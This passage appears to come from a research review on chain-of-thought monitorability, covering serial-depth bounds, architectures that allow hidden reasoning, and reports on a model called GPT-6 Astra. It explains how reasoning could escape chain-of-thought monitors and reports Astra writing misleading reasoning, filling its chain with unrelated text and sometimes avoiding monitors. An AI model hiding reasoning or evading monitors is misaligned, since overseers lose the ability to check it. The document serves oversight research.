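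The recovered model gives only transition probabilities, so however accurate it is, an overseer cannot use it to find out whether a different action would have prevented a particular accident. Nayebi compares two environments, which we can picture as lamps that depend on a hidden coin toss. In one, the coin alone decides whether the lamp comes on, and in the other, pressing a button reverses the coin's effect. The lamp comes on half the time in both, whether or not the agent presses the button, so the world models are identical. But if the agent didn't press the button and the lamp came on, pressing it would have made no difference in the first environment and would have kept the lamp off in the second.

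The recovered model also does not show the agent's own goals or plans. The overseer supplies a goal with every query, and the algorithm infers the world model from these goals and the agent's responses. Inferring a goal from behaviour is a separate problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, and its methods take a world model as an input. An overseer could supply the recovered model, but would also need to observe what the agent does when nobody has given it a goal.

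## Long reasoning: how much can stay unwritten

An overseer who wants to know what a language model is planning can also read its chain of thought. But a model may write out its reasoning even when the task doesn't require it, and it could stop doing so because of training or because it detects that someone is reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that on hard enough tasks a transformer must write out some of its reasoning.

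In an ordinary transformer, results can return to earlier layers only through a written token. One forward pass therefore allows only a limited number of steps in a row, and if a task needs more, part of the computation must pass through the text.

To turn this into a certificate, an overseer needs an upper bound D on the depth of one forward pass and a lower bound N on the depth of the task. If the model writes k tokens before its answer token, it runs k + 1 passes, with a total depth of at most (k + 1) × D. A model that does the task must therefore have written at least N/D − 1 tokens first.

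If D is 10,000 and N is 50,000, the certificate guarantees that the computation ran through at least four written tokens. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens, the certificate doesn't identify which four mattered, and the others could be irrelevant. D and N must also be calculated for the same kind of gate and the same limit on circuit size.

### The depth of one forward pass

Counting layers gives only a rough value for D, because layers differ in complexity and engineers disagree about what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count gates instead. Each gate either combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or applies a smooth or piecewise smooth function to a single number. They define a network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has size at most polynomial in the number of weights. The opaque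 serial depth is the greatest depth between one value that people can read, such as a written token, and the next.

Nobody can find the smallest depth in practice, but any circuit for the network gives an upper bound, and the network's own code describes such a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

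1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four inputs by weights and adds the products, which takes 3 steps.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The neurons in a layer compute in parallel, so adding neurons increases depth only where a later step has to sum their outputs.

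The general algorithm starts at each readable value and follows the computation backwards until it reaches another readable value. At every operation, it adds the operation's own depth to the largest depth among its inputs. For example, adding n numbers has a depth of log2 n, rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a program that does this in a few seconds. The table gives its results for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, next to more careful hand calculations.

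| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

A step in this count can be minor. Most layers of the 1B model attend only to the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. Attention accounts for 71 steps, the feed-forward network for 28, and four operations that only rescale the list of numbers for another 68. Doubling the text length adds only eight steps to the depth of the whole model.

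### Which steps count as readable

The result depends heavily on which values count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user, but suggest testing whether people can use the values to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and whether training pushed the values to imitate human writing or to look good to human readers.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, develop the test based on training into a rule that a developer can apply before training a model. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Under their rule, a model's outputs count as readable if:

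- the model first learned to produce them by imitating text, code, images or other material that people understand;
- developers have not added new symbols or continuous values to the possible outputs; and
- developers have not modified the model to treat the outputs as some other type of data.

The last condition excludes, for example, a system that translates its internal vectors into fluent English and back between steps. The rule also excludes outputs that training treats as continuous numbers and adjusts by backpropagating through them.

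A chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary training, such as reinforcement learning, gradually turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that depends only on the architecture, the training method and how the developer will run the model. A low depth by their definition therefore doesn't mean that anyone can follow the text.

They also define gates differently. A gate can compute any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit may have at most 10^26 gates. The fixed limit is an improvement, since "polynomial in the number of weights" sets no definite limit for any single network. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, the depth is approximately

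L × (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and a width of 1,152, and reads up to 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A detailed count gives 1,954. That is less than half of the 4,490 steps that Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted for the same model, mainly because the more powerful gates can do several small operations at once. A model with 100 layers, a width of 10,000 and a million tokens of text would have a depth of about 9,300.

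Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. If this trend and the current growth in training compute both continue, depth will double every three to four years.

The measure can also overstate a model's capacity for hidden reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, every layer repeatedly normalizes sets of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 steps across 61 layers. These operations use no learned weights, so they can't contribute significant reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition.

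### How architecture changes the limit

Making an ordinary transformer larger increases its depth slowly, but some other designs remove the limit altogether.

| Design | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One forward pass |
| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | One revision of the text |
| Mamba or DeltaNet layers | Moderately longer than an ordinary pass |
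| Whole network looped k times per token | k passes |
| General recurrent layers | Grows in proportion to the text |
| Looped layers that share a cache across loops | Grows in proportion to the text |
| Continuous latent reasoning | One pass for each latent step |
| Memory made of stored internal vectors | No fixed limit |

In a general recurrent layer, each token's state depends on the previous token's state, so a chain of computation can run through the whole text without being written out. Mamba's updates are linear, so a circuit can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, as it can with permutations, and the extra depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. DeltaNet layers can be handled similarly with a somewhat deeper circuit.

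Continuous latent reasoning, as in Meta's COCONUT, feeds the network's final vector back into the first layer without writing a token. After 1,000 steps, the computation is 1,000 times as deep as one pass, which gives a depth of about two million for a model like Gemma 3 1B.

Looping seems easier to limit if each loop has its own cache, the store of vectors that lets a model attend to earlier tokens without recomputing them, because ten loops then multiply the depth by ten. If loops share a cache, the number of loops isn't enough to determine the depth. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only the entries that the same layer wrote for earlier tokens, so the cache never carries a later layer's results to an earlier layer. Suppose a looped model runs ten loops per token but keeps only five sets of entries to save memory, so that loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. When the next token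 goes through loop 1, it reads what the previous token computed in loop 6. It can continue that computation up to its own loop 6 and pass the result to the next token in the same way.

Each token adds about five loops to the chain. After 1,000 tokens the chain can be about 5,000 loops long, although no token went through more than ten. The written tokens could be meaningless filler. An overseer therefore has to know how the cache works as well as how many loops the model runs.

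A text diffusion model revises a whole block of text repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises it up to 48 times. Each revision passes on the current tokens and one vector per position, which blends the tokens the model predicts are likely there. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that the model's depth is 608,016 if these vectors count as unreadable and 23,571 if they count as readable. Those figures are 28.6 and 1.1 times the depth of Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary model DiffusionGemma is based on. The larger figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

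Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors carry hidden information. They limited each blend to its eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, coding and science. Most of the tokens above 3% were guesses at the final text at the same position or nearby. This is good evidence that the current model uses the vectors in a readable way, though the blends still included the tokens' exact probabilities, which could in principle carry other information. Sheffield and colleagues classify the same model as having high depth, because under their rule the vectors are an extra output that people cannot read directly.

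The larger figure may also overstate how much reasoning the revisions allow. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) proves that some diffusion models built on a fixed-depth network can solve only problems in TC0, however many revisions they make. The proof assumes that the model has learned its target distribution well and that the complexity of the output doesn't grow, so it may not cover DiffusionGemma.

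All of these figures are upper bounds, so comparing them can mislead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, have lower depth than other models. Their program gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 28 layers, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 26B and only 13,750 for the ordinary Gemma 4 31B.

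### How many tokens a model must write

The certificate also needs a lower bound for the task. Some theorists have tried to bound the number of written tokens without measuring depth. Most of their results concern hard attention, in which each head takes information only from the best-matching position instead of averaging over many.

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, found exactly how many tokens a single layer with one such head must write, including the answer. That number equals the task's rank. If you work out the answer by asking yes-or-no questions about single symbols, such as "is the third symbol a 5?", the rank is the smallest number of yes answers that is enough for every input. Questions answered "no" don't count. A head that picks its best match can replace one series of questions that ends in a yes.

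Following a chain of t entries through a long enough table takes exactly t tokens, and extra heads don't help. For one head, the proof uses an opponent who fills in the table while answering questions. Each yes answer reveals one entry, always with a value that hasn't come up before. After t − 1 answers, at least one link of the chain is still unknown, so the final value could be almost anything. Finding the position of the k-th 1 in a string likewise takes k tokens.

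These results hold at any width and precision but cover only one layer. For one layer of ordinary attention, Peng and colleagues proved a bound proportional to t for chains of up to about √(n/(Hdp)) entries. For the 32-head layer discussed earlier, that is only about four entries in a table of a million.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, cover any fixed number of layers. They prove that the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input for several tasks. These include deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, computing the middle digit of a product, finding a median, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. For odd and even, the proof has three steps:

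1. Fix some of the input bits so that they capture the heads' attention. Every internal value then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't depend on the input's length.
2. Fix more bits until every written token is determined. With H heads in each of L layers, this takes at most c × H × L bits per token.
3. If the model wrote few tokens, many bits are still free, yet the answer is already determined. But flipping any free bit would change whether the number of 1s is odd, so the model must be wrong on some input.

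The proof doesn't give a useful value for c. Even if c were 1, a network with 100 layers of 32 heads would have to write only about 300 tokens for a million bits. A related theorem is more relevant to oversight because it concerns what the model writes. Under hard attention, a chain of thought consisting only of dots would have to grow faster than any power of n, so a chain of thought of practical length must contain information.

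However, actual transformers can average over positions, so they can tell odd from even without writing anything down. Amiri and colleagues list as an open problem whether other kinds of attention allow much shorter chains of thought that networks can learn in practice. In their experiments, small networks learned the task on strings of up to 500 bits when they wrote down at least about every third intermediate result.

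In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) use a different simplified model. Wherever the text is cut in two, only a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of individual tokens can cross the cut. They prove that, in this model, the number of written tokens needed to decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s is proportional to the string's length. The same holds for finding connected points in a network, and for checking whether two earlier numbers and the last one add up to a multiple of a given number.

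The two simplified models differ on which tasks require writing. Telling whether the number of 1s is odd or even takes a long chain of thought with hard attention but none in Tomlinson and colleagues' model, where a one-bit summary is enough. Their bound for majority also depends on the summary staying the same size as the input grows. A 20-bit summary can hold the number of 1s in a million-bit input, and a real model carries far more than 20 bits at each position.

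Tomlinson and colleagues found that on all three tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote a number of tokens roughly proportional to the input size, and that its accuracy fell substantially when they allowed it too few. This agrees with their theorem, but the theorem doesn't require this behaviour at these sizes, so it could have other causes, such as the methods the model learned in training.

### Which tasks have a proven depth

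A lower bound on depth would apply to every kind of attention, but complexity theory has few useful ones. The simple bound for a task that depends on a million inputs is only 20 steps. Nobody has proved that any problem in NEXP needs depth that grows faster than log n. Such a proof would settle the open question of whether TC0 contains all of NEXP. Without assuming a conjecture, theorists can't prove a bound anywhere near the thousands of steps in one forward pass.

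The usual conjecture is that, for some problems with polynomial-time algorithms, circuits of polynomial size need a depth that eventually exceeds every fixed power of log n. If so, every P-complete problem needs such depth. A P-complete problem is one that has a polynomial-time algorithm and to which all other such problems reduce. Liu and colleagues list several examples, such as computing the output of a given circuit and predicting the states of a row of cells that update by eight simple rules. They argue that simulating colliding particles and answering mathematical questions are also inherently serial.

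They acknowledge that this concerns the worst case, and that a shallow computation may solve most practical instances or approximate the answer well enough. The conjecture also gives no number for a particular length. For a million inputs, (log2 n)^3 is about 8,000, which is less than the depth Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted for Gemma 3 12B. A school word problem with ten arithmetic operations needs a depth of at most ten once the model has identified the operations.

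Planning is the example most relevant to safety. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that choosing the best actions is P-complete when each action has several possible outcomes with known probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this as a reason to expect a shallow network to struggle to do much planning in one pass. But Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that planning is easy to do in parallel when every action has only one possible outcome.

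A circuit can find the best plan over many moves without much sequential computation by repeatedly doubling the length of the routes it considers. It starts with the reward for each single move, combines these into the best two-move routes, then the best four-move routes, and so on. With 1,000 possible situations, each doubling takes 11 steps, one for an addition and ten for a maximum over 1,000 midpoints. Ten doublings therefore find the best routes of 1,024 moves at a depth of only 110. Such a circuit needs billions of gates, and no one has shown that a language model plans this way, but a limit on depth can't exclude it.

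One version of planning has a bound that doesn't depend on a conjecture. Pérez, Shirmohammadi and co-authors proved that planning under uncertainty is EXPTIME-complete if the number of moves is given in binary, where a few digits can specify an enormous number. The problem therefore provably takes more than polynomial time. Tomlinson and colleagues explain that if every algorithm needs time t(n) and a forward pass takes time proportional to n², the model must write at least about t(n)/n² tokens. For this planning problem, the number of tokens must therefore grow faster than any fixed power of n in the worst case.

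This bound still isn't a practical certificate, because it doesn't give a length at which writing becomes necessary. Tomlinson and colleagues note that time bounds strong enough for this method are virtually nonexistent for problems with polynomial-time algorithms. None of these results proves that a practical task of realistic size needs more depth than a current model has in one pass. To find out whether a model has to write its reasoning on a particular task, an overseer must test it without a chain of thought.

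### Legible, complete and faithful text

Even a valid lower bound would certify only that information passes through the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could give its tokens meanings that people can't decode. They expect current models to write understandably because pretraining on human text trained them to use words as people do, but warn that further reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that transformers can in principle hide a computation in fluent text so well that no efficient test would detect it.

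An overseer can check for hidden meanings in a chain of thought by having another system paraphrase it. If the model then does much worse, it may have relied on something other than the ordinary meaning, although unfamiliar wording alone can also reduce performance. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this check could miss hidden reasoning that a model uses only rarely.

The text may also be clear but incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) separately from coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning behind the answer). A depth bound guarantees neither, because any part of the computation that fits into one forward pass can stay unwritten. Developers can also train a model to do several previously written steps in a single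 pass without changing its opaque serial depth.

The text also doesn't have to give the real reasons for what the model does. Suppose a model needs thousands of written steps to design a piece of software, but only a few internal steps to decide to put a weakness in it. The model could write out the whole design honestly and give a harmless reason for the weak part. Korbak and colleagues caution that harmful reasoning may stay hidden even on a hard task, and that some dangerous actions may require little reasoning.

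## The serial-depth argument and the models of 2026

No theorem shows which practical tasks need a written chain of thought, so researchers measure what models can do without one. They ask for an immediate answer and check that the model writes nothing before it. If depth is the main limit on what models can do this way, deeper models should do better, and results should improve slowly while depth grows slowly.

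### Time horizons without written reasoning

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability with more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks and reported the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. To estimate it, researchers work out how long each question takes people, fit a curve to the model's success rate against that time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of just over three minutes, and horizons had been doubling about once a year. At that rate, going from three minutes to an hour would take more than four years.

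A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean a longer chain of steps. A question can take a person three minutes because it needs ten calculations in a row, or because the person has to look up a fact. A model that has memorized the fact can answer the second kind of question with very little depth.

It is also hard to know whether a test shows a model's full ability. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may fail without a chain of thought because the instruction to answer at once doesn't elicit its best performance. Testers can fine-tune the model on similar questions, but enough fine-tuning may teach it a new ability instead of measuring one it already had.

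Depth has grown much more slowly than these horizons. If the trends described by Sheffield and colleagues continue, the depth of open models will grow by about 22% a year. But a small increase in depth might have a large effect on the horizon. Among the open models that Gould and colleagues tested, those with twice the horizon had only about 1.3 times as many layers. At 22% a year, depth would grow by that factor every 16 months, which is not far from the observed doubling time of the horizons.

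This calculation probably overstates the effect of depth. Gould and colleagues were not confident in the figure of 1.3 because the models also differed in other ways. For example, deeper models usually have more weights. The 22% is also a projection from the growth in training compute, but the open models that Sheffield and colleagues examined have hardly become deeper since GPT-4, apart from the recent Kimi-K3. Depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row, and a model can improve a great deal before it reaches that limit.

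### Reports of a looped architecture

In early September 2026, OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra. The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) that the model used a looped architecture, which runs some of the same layers several times before writing each token. The idea was not new. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, so it has the depth of a 44-layer model but stores the weights of only 22 layers.

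A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more unwritten computation before each token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, explains the commercial appeal by citing studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Developers can also increase the number of loops after training. The research model Huginn was trained with about 32 loops per token and can run with 64. A low number of loops in a current product therefore doesn't limit what the same weights could do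 later.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on the social network X. He and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He added that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture.

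The comparison with GPT-4 is imprecise because OpenAI has never published that model's depth. Astra could also be more than twice as deep as the models it replaced. For example, if GPT-4 had a depth of 100 units and a later model had 70, Astra could have a depth of 190, which is within a factor of two of GPT-4 but 2.7 times the later model's depth. Sheffield and colleagues find it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so they think a two- or threefold increase is possible.

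### What the system card reported

OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on September 3. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more than earlier models with written reasoning switched off, even on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured the change on competition mathematics. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two rows are for controllability, which is how often a model follows an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase.

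| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Controllability (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Controllability, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The horizon grew by a factor of 8.6, or about three doublings, which would take three years at the rate Gould and colleagues found. AISI warned that the figure for Astra might be too high because the model might have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also had little time for its tests.

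Astra's reasoning was still mostly readable. AISI found that the model wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more phrases with no clear meaning, although some of them would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible late in long tasks.

In its own tests, OpenAI found that the main problem was how little Astra wrote. Its chains of thought were shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and some were empty or nearly empty, so they left out evidence about what the model was doing. In several tests, the difference between the models largely disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of equal length. In a few tests, Astra wrote as if it had reached an answer independently when a hint in the prompt had influenced it.

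In one example from the controllability tests, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of a sunlit desk and then gave the right name. The question requires recall and very little computation, so the depth argument does not imply that Astra had to write anything useful.

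Astra sometimes avoided monitors in tests that pushed it to do so, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide its reasoning on tasks that require a long chain of thought. That agrees with the serial-depth argument, but it doesn't show that depth is the reason. A model might need to write out its reasoning because it hasn't learned to do the task any other way.

### A test of serial arithmetic

An independent tester tried a task that depends more directly on sequential steps. The prompt gives four variables small starting values, then changes them line by line, for example with b = b − d and then d = a + 1. The model must immediately give the final value of one variable. Astra handled chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times as long as GPT-4 before its success rate fell to 50%.

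The tester then found that on some long but simple chains, Astra could apparently use statistical shortcuts to predict the result without doing every step. Multiplication and division in the original task made some results much more likely than others. For instance, dividing a positive number by a larger one and rounding down always gives 0, so the steps before it no longer matter. So the tester made two new versions, one with only swaps and one with only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation, in which any value remains possible. Every model did worse on these, but Astra still went about three times as far as the others.

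Even this smaller lead doesn't prove a large increase in depth. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula for permutations, a network needs only eight more layers to track four times as many swaps, though their small trained networks needed about ten. Astra tracked more swaps without writing, but we can't tell from its answers alone how many steps it takes in a row.

### What could explain the improvement

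Astra may be deeper than its predecessors. At 1.3 times as many layers per doubling, AISI's three doublings would correspond to about 2.3 times the depth, which is within the range that Sheffield and colleagues consider possible. They say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of Astra's lower monitorability, but they do not claim to know the cause. The numerical match is weak evidence, because the 1.3 figure also reflects the models' other differences, and running the same layers again may help less than adding new ones.

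If Astra does loop, OpenAI could run it with fewer loops and measure how far its horizon falls. The result could be misleading, since a model always trained with four loops may do badly with two simply because it wasn't trained that way. Training two otherwise identical models with different numbers of loops would be more reliable, though much more expensive.

A model can also make better use of the depth it has. Training might enable it to do in ten layers what used to take twenty, or to work on several parts of a problem in parallel. Researchers could test this by comparing models with the same architecture but different training. They could also record the layer at which each intermediate result appears, then replace that result to check whether the model uses it, as experimenters have done with multi-hop questions. If the newer model completed the same steps in fewer layers, better use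 of depth would explain at least part of the gain.

Shortcuts and memorized problems would inflate the scores without any improvement in serial reasoning. Newly written problems rule out memorization. To detect shortcuts, a tester can change one early step so that the correct answer changes, and check whether the model's answer changes too. A model that skips the early steps will often give the old answer.

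The cache design could also matter, since a looped model's depth grows with the length of the text if its loops share a cache. Pachocki's statement excludes such a design if he counted depth over the whole text, as Sheffield and colleagues do, but not if he counted it for a single token.

The arithmetic test would suit a model with a shared cache, because the steps appear in the order the model has to do them. It could update the running result as it read each line. Reversing the order of the lines would prevent this, but an ordinary transformer might also find reversed problems harder, so a drop in accuracy wouldn't be conclusive. Success on extremely long chains would be stronger evidence, but only if the chains had no shortcut, which nobody can currently prove for a practical task. A description of the cache from OpenAI would be far more informative than any of these tests.

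### What has come out since September

Pachocki had promised to share more about Astra's architecture. In November, he and fourteen colleagues published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which covers the causes of the trend more generally. They studied controllability and ability without a chain of thought, and treated both as imperfect signs of how hard a model is to monitor.

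Some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought, and so did lower perplexity in the base model, meaning better text prediction before any further training. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. Pachocki and his colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

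These findings support the first two explanations, more depth and better use of it, but don't show how much each contributed to Astra. OpenAI had earlier said in the system card that it was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's higher controllability. That left open whether they caused its longer horizon, and OpenAI reported that controllability and horizon had risen together.

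OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week after the November paper, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 covered only the frontier models of September, so an overseer can't use it to bound the newer model's depth. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the wider trend has continued. Its tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

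### Proposals to report depth

In the week after Astra's release, the public debate about its depth relied on a news report and a one-sentence comparison with a model whose own depth is secret. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes what developers could disclose instead:

1. They would regularly report the serial depth of their most capable models, with outside verification, and say whether those models can exchange internal vectors with one another.
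2. They would share their evidence about how easy the models are to monitor, for example every six months, and let outside experts check it and run their own experiments.
3. They would publish a policy on architectures that allow more unwritten reasoning, including how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research. Outside experts could then study a new design while it was still easy to abandon. The verifiers wouldn't have to see the architecture. Redwood suggests interviews with employees could be enough, if employees also had a way to tell the verifiers about false reports.

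A developer can calculate serial depth before training begins, which gives it a practical advantage over behavioural tests. The calculation would also make the most drastic changes obvious, such as the thousandfold increase in depth that continuous latent reasoning allows. Increasing depth that much by scaling up ordinary transformers would take decades.

Others have asked for something similar. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications. *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, recommends that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on. The report is based partly on 25 expert interviews.

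Companies have commercial reasons to keep their architectures secret, and Redwood concedes that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property. A depth figure alone would reveal fairly little. Under the formula Sheffield and colleagues give for standard transformers, a model of width 10,000 that reads a million tokens has 93 steps per layer, and doubling the width adds only four steps per layer. A competitor could estimate how many layers a token passes through but would learn almost nothing about the width. The figure also wouldn't reveal whether the model loops, because it would be nearly the same for 100 layers run once and 50 layers run twice.

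A more serious objection is that developers could make the figure look better than it should. A developer that searched harder for a shallow circuit would report a lower number. To address this, Redwood proposes reporting depth as a multiple of an open model's depth and applying the same simplifications to both. A developer could also report a model's depth at a low number of loops and later run the model with more. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report the greatest depth used in practice, and suggest that the greatest depth at which the model could easily run would also be informative.

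Some kinds of hidden reasoning would barely affect the figure. Agents that pass parts of their caches to one another could communicate without readable text while adding little depth. For groups of agents, Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure, the total amount of computation in a system whose parts exchange information without readable text. A shallow model might also learn from a deeper model's outputs, including skills it couldn't have learned alone, so Sheffield and colleagues want developers to disclose such training.

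A figure can also mislead when nobody intends it to, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's does because of its repeated normalizations. One remedy that Sheffield and colleagues suggest for this flaw in their definition is to allow gates with two 256-bit inputs instead of two 32-bit ones. A single gate could then take all sixteen 32-bit numbers in each normalization and perform the operation however many times the model repeated it. But larger gates could also absorb learned parts of a network unless the definition treated the weights as inputs, and a larger table of numbers would bring the original problem back.

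A company could instead ask to leave such operations out, and justify this by disclosing how little computation they do and how few learned weights they use. That works for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but other cases are less clear. Kimi-K3's high depth comes from its DeltaNet layers. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers. Each exception that depends on judgement gives developers another chance to argue for a lower depth.

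These errors are small compared with a thousandfold increase, so depth works well for detecting a switch to reasoning in internal vectors. It is less useful for detecting a twofold or threefold increase, the size in dispute for Astra. A report that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's would have given little warning that its horizon had grown more than eightfold since GPT-5.6 Sol.

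Redwood therefore suggests that companies could also report how each new method affects a model's ability without a chain of thought, compared with its overall ability. The two usually improve together. If a new architecture improved ability without a chain of thought much more than past models with the same overall gain did, outsiders would have reason to suspect that it allowed more hidden reasoning, even if its reported depth had barely changed.

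## Same behaviour, different mechanism: what behaviour cannot settle

Serial depth limits how many steps a model can take before it writes something down, but models of the same depth can still use different algorithms for the same task. Researchers have studied this most closely in modular addition, where a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

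### Two ways to add on a clock face

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to do modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls its method the clock algorithm. The network represents each number as a point on a circle, so for addition modulo 12, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. To add 10 and 3, it multiplies the coordinates of the points at 300° and 90° according to the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. The result is the point at 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

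Zhong and colleagues then trained a similar network with fixed attention weights, so its attention layer could not do this multiplication. This network used a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two points, and the answer is twice the midpoint's angle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies at 15°, and doubling gives 30°. The pairs 12 + 1 and 5 + 8 also make 1. Their midpoints lie at 15° and 195°, on the same line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 30°. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices.

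The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have the same midpoint, so the network can't distinguish them, although their sums are 8 and 10. Nearly opposite pairs give a weak signal because their midpoint is close to the centre. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is 0.26 from the centre, compared with 0.97 for 12 and 1. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in a different order on each. In a pizza network for p = 59, one circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, and three circles gave it for 91.4%.

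Pizza and clock networks that add correctly give the same answers, but the scores behind those answers can differ. A pizza network should be less confident about nearly opposite numbers, while a clock network's confidence should not depend on the distance between them. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 (confidence depends entirely on the distance) to 1 (not at all). The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. So a tester who records scores as well as answers can learn more about the mechanism.

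### Whether these are two algorithms

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed this division. They argued that all these networks follow one scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a trained network, each neuron responds to one frequency, meaning the number of turns its circle makes as the input goes from 0 to p. The neurons at each frequency narrow the answer down to a group of candidates, and only one candidate belongs to every group.

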